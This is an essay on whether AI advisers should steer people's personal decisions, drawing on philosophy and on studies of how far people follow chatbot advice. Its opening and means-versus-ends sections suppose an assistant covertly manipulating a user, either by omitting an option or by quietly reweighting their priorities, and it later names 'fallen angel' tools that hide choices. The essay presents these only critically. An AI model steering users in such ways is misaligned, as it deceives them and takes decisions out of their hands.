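An assistant with nothing to gain from a person's choice may still try to steer it because it expects the person to be better off with a particular option. Suppose the person with the job offer pastes in the employer's letter without reading to the end. The letter offers a third arrangement, working two days a week in the new city, and the assistant predicts that the travel would wear them out. It could mention the arrangement and argue against it, or leave it out of its summary. Either might spare them an exhausting year, but if the assistant left it out, they would never know they had the option.

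### Helping with someone's aims or replacing them

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin calls an act paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, in the belief that it will benefit them. Omissions can be paternalistic too, so the assistant would be acting paternalistically if it left the arrangement out for the person's own good. Arguing against the arrangement isn't paternalistic, because the person still learns about the option and can reply that they get their best work done on trains. If they had asked for only the most promising options, the assistant could leave one out without being paternalistic, as long as it judged "promising" by their standards.

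Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and co-author of *Nudge*, distinguishes paternalism about means from paternalism about ends. A satnav influences only the means, since it steers drivers towards the destination they entered. An assistant does the same if it takes a person's priorities as given and warns them when an option serves those priorities badly. It replaces the person's ends if it decides that they care too little about their partner and adjusts its advice without telling them.

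Even a small correction to the person's weights can change the recommendation. With weights of 0.55 for the relationship, 0.30 for work and 0.15 for income, moving scored 0.61 and staying 0.59. If the assistant raises the relationship's weight to 0.60 and reduces the other two in proportion, staying leads by the same margin after rounding. The person would think the recommendation followed from their own priorities.

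Means and ends are harder to separate when people describe their aims loosely. An assistant that decides what someone means by "relationship first" without asking has partly chosen that person's aim for them.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a bystander may hold back someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because they don't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn them and let them decide. An assistant that gives advice can almost always warn its user, so Mill's argument for interfering rarely applies to it. The argument fits better when the assistant also acts for its user. If someone tells it at 2 a.m. to email a resignation letter, it could reasonably ask for confirmation first.

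### The case for steering

Sunstein's "Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI" (2024) starts from the premise that people make predictable mistakes because they lack information and give too little weight to downsides they will face later. A choice engine is a tool that helps a particular person choose, for example by recommending a few options out of hundreds. Sunstein thinks AI could make such tools valuable, but wants them to preserve freedom of choice because people care about different things. He also warns that the engines may have too little information, be biased themselves or serve the interests of whoever controls them.

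Some evidence suggests that AI can correct predictable mistakes. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment with 3,793 British and American adults. It used four scenarios, each designed to trigger a known bias, such as sticking with a plan because of money already spent on it. Some people got no AI help, some could click for advice, some saw advice automatically, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. AI reduced bias in some cases, but its effect depended on the design of the AI help and on the bias.

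AI advisers make predictable mistakes too. For example, they use rules of thumb when giving financial advice, and Vereckey adds that they let investment portfolios drift instead of rebalancing them.

Defenders of steering also argue that nobody who presents options can avoid it. An assistant has to put something first, and the order may affect what people choose. That is a good reason to lead with the option that seems best for the person, but it doesn't justify hiding another option, because the assistant can easily list all three.

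### The case against steering

The assistant may be wrong about the person. Suppose that it picks the better of two options for 75 out of 100 users. If it hides the other option, 75 people end up with the better one. If it shows both and argues for its pick, the result depends on how well people recognise bad advice:

| Bad picks rejected | Good picks rejected | People who end up with the better option |
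|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 80 |
| 20% | 10% | 72.5 |

If an assistant is right 75% of the time, showing people both options gives better results than following its pick only if they are more than three times as likely to reject a bad pick as a good one. If it is right 90% of the time, they must be more than nine times as likely. The argument for leaving people the choice because they can catch errors therefore gets weaker as assistants improve.

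People catch some errors. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt an AI system's moral advice when it justified the advice badly. But *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports a study in which access to AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, while accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. Such a large fall suggests that much of the advice was wrong and few people noticed. Those questions had right answers, however, and people may be better at spotting bad advice about their own relationship because they know most of the facts.

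Even a perfectly accurate assistant would not settle who should decide, because people also value making their own decisions. The economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz measured what people would give up to keep control of a choice in "The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights" (2014), and found that most valued control beyond any benefit it brought them. In Chang's account of hard choices, a person's own commitment to an option can also create a reason to choose it, which an assistant's choice could not do.

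Someone worn out by months of indecision may sensibly ask an assistant to pick for them, much as they might ask a friend. Choosing for them isn't paternalistic, because they asked, but the assistant should tell them if the choice depended on a guess about what they care about.

### What a fully informed self would want

An assistant could claim that it steers people only where they would steer themselves if they knew enough. The philosophical basis for this claim is ideal-adviser theories. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, what is good for a person is what they would want for their actual self if they were fully and vividly informed and made no errors in reasoning. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids.

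A fully informed version of a person advises the person as they actually are. The informed version might be confident enough to enjoy managing forty people, but would still have to consider whether the actual, more nervous person would enjoy it.

This theory suits an assistant that learns values, because it starts from what the person wants and corrects only their mistakes. But it is hard to say what the informed self would be like. David Sobel argued in 1994 that full information would have to include what each possible life is like from the inside, and that one mind may be unable to hold and compare it all. He also worried that such a self might look down on an ordinary life, as a healthy person might think life after severe brain damage not worth living. Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that taking in so much information could change a person so deeply that the original person would have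 no particular reason to trust the resulting adviser.

Even if these problems have answers, an assistant still could not verify what the informed self would say. Lonnie's case is an exception, because he can drink some water, feel better and agree. With the job offer, the informed self knows how both lives would turn out, but the person will live only one of them. Being glad a year later proves little, since they may have come to value whichever life they chose.

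Developers could test the smaller claim that an assistant can predict how particular facts, such as a job's real working hours, would change people's choices. The assistant would make its predictions, then tell people the facts and see what they choose. Accurate predictions would show that it understood how those people respond to information, but not that it knew what they would want if they knew everything.

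An assistant that thinks a person would agree with it if they had its information can usually just give them that information. If they still disagree, they may have missed something, or the assistant may have misunderstood what they care about. The assistant can't consult a fully informed version of the person to find out which.

### Whether following AI advice makes people better off

If assistants knew best, people should benefit from taking their advice. A large randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, comes close to testing this. 山下 (2026), in *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査*, describes the newest version, in which 6,474 British adults talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B or Gemini 3 Pro. Most discussed a problem with their health, work or relationships, while a comparison group chatted about hobbies and interests.

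Two to three weeks later, 74.6% to 79.3% of people in the groups that had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of the hobby group for advice that came up in their chat. ぱふぅ家のホームページ's *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a page on a Japanese personal website, reports that about 64% followed the advice even when the problem was very serious. For high-stakes advice, the figure was above 65%. People were only slightly more cautious when the stakes were higher.

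The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over chatting about hobbies. People in both groups felt better straight after the conversation, though those who had discussed a problem improved less. By the follow-up, both groups were back to about where they had started. People who followed the advice did report greater well-being, but so did those who followed advice about hobbies. People who followed either kind of advice may have been more ready to make changes in their lives.

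This is evidence against the claim that a general chatbot knows best, but it doesn't show that the advice was bad. The trial covered one conversation and a few weeks, and the right decision about a job could easily make someone more anxious for the first month. The trial also measured general well-being, which could miss a benefit such as keeping a promise to a partner. Because the comparison group used a chatbot too, the trial can't show how either group would have felt without one.

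The trial also provides little evidence on whether people would reject bad advice, because a filter removed harmful replies from the models before anyone saw them. The filter flagged 0.33% of replies, and without it 73 participants would have seen at least one of these. The high rates at which people followed advice therefore apply to mostly harmless advice.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier version of the trial, with 2,302 people and only GPT-4o. For randomly selected participants, the model received their demographic details, questionnaire answers and answers about the problem they wanted to discuss. This personalisation raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Instructing the model to give more actionable advice made no reliable difference.

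Personalised advice also led to slightly higher well-being at the follow-up than unpersonalised advice, but no higher than in the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues think personalisation probably offset some of the negative effect of dwelling on a problem. The model didn't have a value profile, so an assistant that had learned someone's priorities might help them more. Or it might just persuade them more often, and counting how many people follow the advice wouldn't show which had happened.

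### Asking for a decision or for help in deciding

Users can also ask the assistant to decide for them. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng and colleagues extend their distinction between asking for verdicts and asking for considerations to four kinds of personal task. The table applies these four kinds to the job offer and shows how often people asked for the answer in two public collections of chatbot conversations.

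| Task | Asking for the answer | Asking for help | Share asking for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | "Why doesn't my partner want to move?" | "What are some reasons a partner might not want to move?" | Over 90% |
| Judging right and wrong | "Is it selfish to go?" | "What might make going fair or unfair?" | Over 90% |
| Choosing what to do | "Should I take the job?" | "What are my options?" | 44–45% |
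| Writing something personal | "Write a message telling my partner" | "Make my draft kinder" | 52–56% |

The first two figures may partly reflect how people normally talk. Few people would ask a friend for "some reasons a partner might not want to move", even if they hope to hear several. The researchers used a model to classify requests by their wording, so the results don't show what people did with the answers.

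Cheng and colleagues also analysed about 141,000 messages that 52 Americans had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. Among each user's personal questions, the odds of asking for an answer instead of help rose by about 40% a year. At that rate, someone who began by asking for an answer half the time would do so 58% of the time a year later. Users asked more often for decisions and interpretations, and less often for options.

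The trend is less clear in other measures. As a share of everything these people sent, requests for answers stayed about the same, partly because people asked for fewer ready-written personal messages. In WildChat, which covers April 2023 to May 2024, the overall share didn't change significantly either, though requests for options fell there too. Large improvements in the models over those years may also explain some of the changes.

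Most participants misjudged their own habits. Asking for a decision was their most common use, but they ranked it third. They ranked asking for different perspectives second, although it was second from last. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use.

After seeing their results, 23 said they used AI more than they wanted to and 25 said the amount was about right; 19 planned to ask for answers less often. When asked how AI should respond to their personal questions, 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, only 6 leaned towards being told what to do, and 24 wanted an equal balance of the two. The wording may have influenced them, since the report contrasted "Tell me what to think or do" with "Help me work it out myself", and the second sounds more admirable.

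People may also defer to AI more than they would to another person. In a separate experiment, 520 people discussed a decision with a language model labelled as either AI or human. Requests for answers made up 20.0% of messages to the "AI" and 11.1% of messages to the "human". The model had different instructions in the two groups, so its behaviour may explain some of the gap.

### What developers and designers propose

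OpenAI's "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI" (October 2026) reorganised the company's public rules for its models around five values, including human agency and care, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Within limits set by OpenAI, models should serve what people value, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest evidence of that. For the person who says "relationship first" but has twice moved for work, this gives more weight to what they say than to what they have done. But "ordinarily" allows exceptions, and a model designed to consider someone's welfare could make one whenever it assesses their choice as bad for them.

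Anthropic's constitution, a January 2026 statement of how its Claude models should behave, addresses this conflict more directly. It says Claude should consider people's long-term well-being without being paternalistic. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favour their autonomy. The constitution accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. This condition is a modest version of the ideal-adviser test and is just as hard to check during a conversation.

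Models may be poor at guessing which kind of reliance people would endorse. Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to infer whether users wanted a fast answer, to learn, or to work things out themselves. The models chose "fast answer" for 47 to 58% of the requests. The 52 people who donated their chats had mostly wanted balance or help with their own thinking, but the models classified other people's requests, so the two results are not directly comparable.

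*Design Sketches* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes possible tools to help people make decisions. One would prepare a briefing that sets out the main trade-offs and uncertainties and lets the person change the assumptions. Another would coach people by asking probing questions and helping them separate what they want from what they think they should want. A third would warn people when they may be about to do something they would seriously regret.

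Forethought calls related tools that constrain or manipulate choices "fallen angels". The technology used to advise people could also be used in this way. For example, a system has to predict that someone will regret moving for a job before it can warn them, and it could use the same prediction to hide the job advert from them.

Gwern Branwen's *Guardian Angels* (2026) goes furthest in putting the user in charge. Branwen, an independent writer on AI, proposes training a model to emulate one person's values and personality so closely that it can act for them. When unsure, the model would ask the person and learn permanently from the answer. Branwen argues that it should strengthen the person instead of replacing them, help them develop their ideals, and never steer them in ways that don't come from their own values. It also should not be bound by any developer's rules about acceptable opinions.

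Copying a person's values exactly would remove the developer's paternalism, but it would also reproduce the person's mistakes, such as refusing promotions out of fear. Helping them develop their ideals would require some view of which changes count as development, and a copy of their present values doesn't supply one.

The questions may not catch these errors either. Branwen wants them to dwindle to a few hard ones a day, selected by the model's own uncertainty, which would miss any errors the model makes confidently. The proposal also treats the person as the authority on the correct answer, although people facing a hard choice often don't have one yet. In summer 2026, Branwen was still exploring a first prototype, trained on his own writing.

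### Features that leave the decision with the user

Before giving advice, an assistant can ask which way the person is leaning and why. The advice then can't influence their answer, and they can compare the two. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using decisions about healthier meals. Some participants had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, and others had to wait for it or request it. As a group, these designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than showing the suggestion with an explanation did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that relied on user ratings would probably remove them.

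After giving a recommendation, the assistant could ask whether the person feels relieved or disappointed. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that people's reactions to a coin flip reflect what they already preferred. Similarly, someone's disappointment at a recommendation to move might reveal that they had been hoping for permission to stay. Researchers have not yet tested whether this still works when the recommendation comes with persuasive arguments.

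The assistant should also show what would change its advice. With the weights above, moving wins by only 0.02, so it could say:

- Staying would win if the relationship carried more than 57% of the weight instead of 55%.
- Staying would win if the new salary were below about $63,300.
- Staying would win if moving scored less than about 0.36 for the relationship instead of 0.4.

From the last point, the person learns that the recommendation depends on a guess about their relationship that nobody could make so precisely. They may learn more from that than from the recommendation itself. Forethought has only sketched its briefing tool, which would let people explore such changes, and there seems to be no published test of this feature with real personal decisions.

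Editable weights would let the person correct the assistant directly. However, "Overcoming Algorithm Aversion" (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly, and that how much they could adjust them made little difference. Sliders for the weights could therefore win people's trust without giving them much control. To give them more, the assistant should show how the result changes as a slider moves, and let people add considerations as well as reweight the existing ones.

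Developers can also make models less directive. When Cheng and colleagues told models that the user wanted to figure the matter out themselves, the models gave fewer direct verdicts and interpretations. Extra training had a similar effect on four small models. But when people compared replies, they chose the less directive one only 46% of the time. When asked which reply would help them develop their own interpretation, they chose the less directive one 53% of the time, which is not reliably more than half. The researchers didn't test whether anyone made better decisions.

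Constant disagreement is a poor substitute for these features. In the three-week study of sycophantic models, people whose chatbot regularly challenged them asked for answers in 5.5% of messages, compared with 5.4% for those whose chatbot flattered them and 4.4% for those with a balanced one.

People should be able to choose how much help they get with each decision. Someone might let the assistant pick a restaurant but want only questions and options about a job. Because people misjudge how often they ask the assistant to decide for them, it could occasionally show them a count and ask if they are happy with it. Nineteen people planned to cut back after seeing such a report, but nobody has yet measured whether they changed what they asked.
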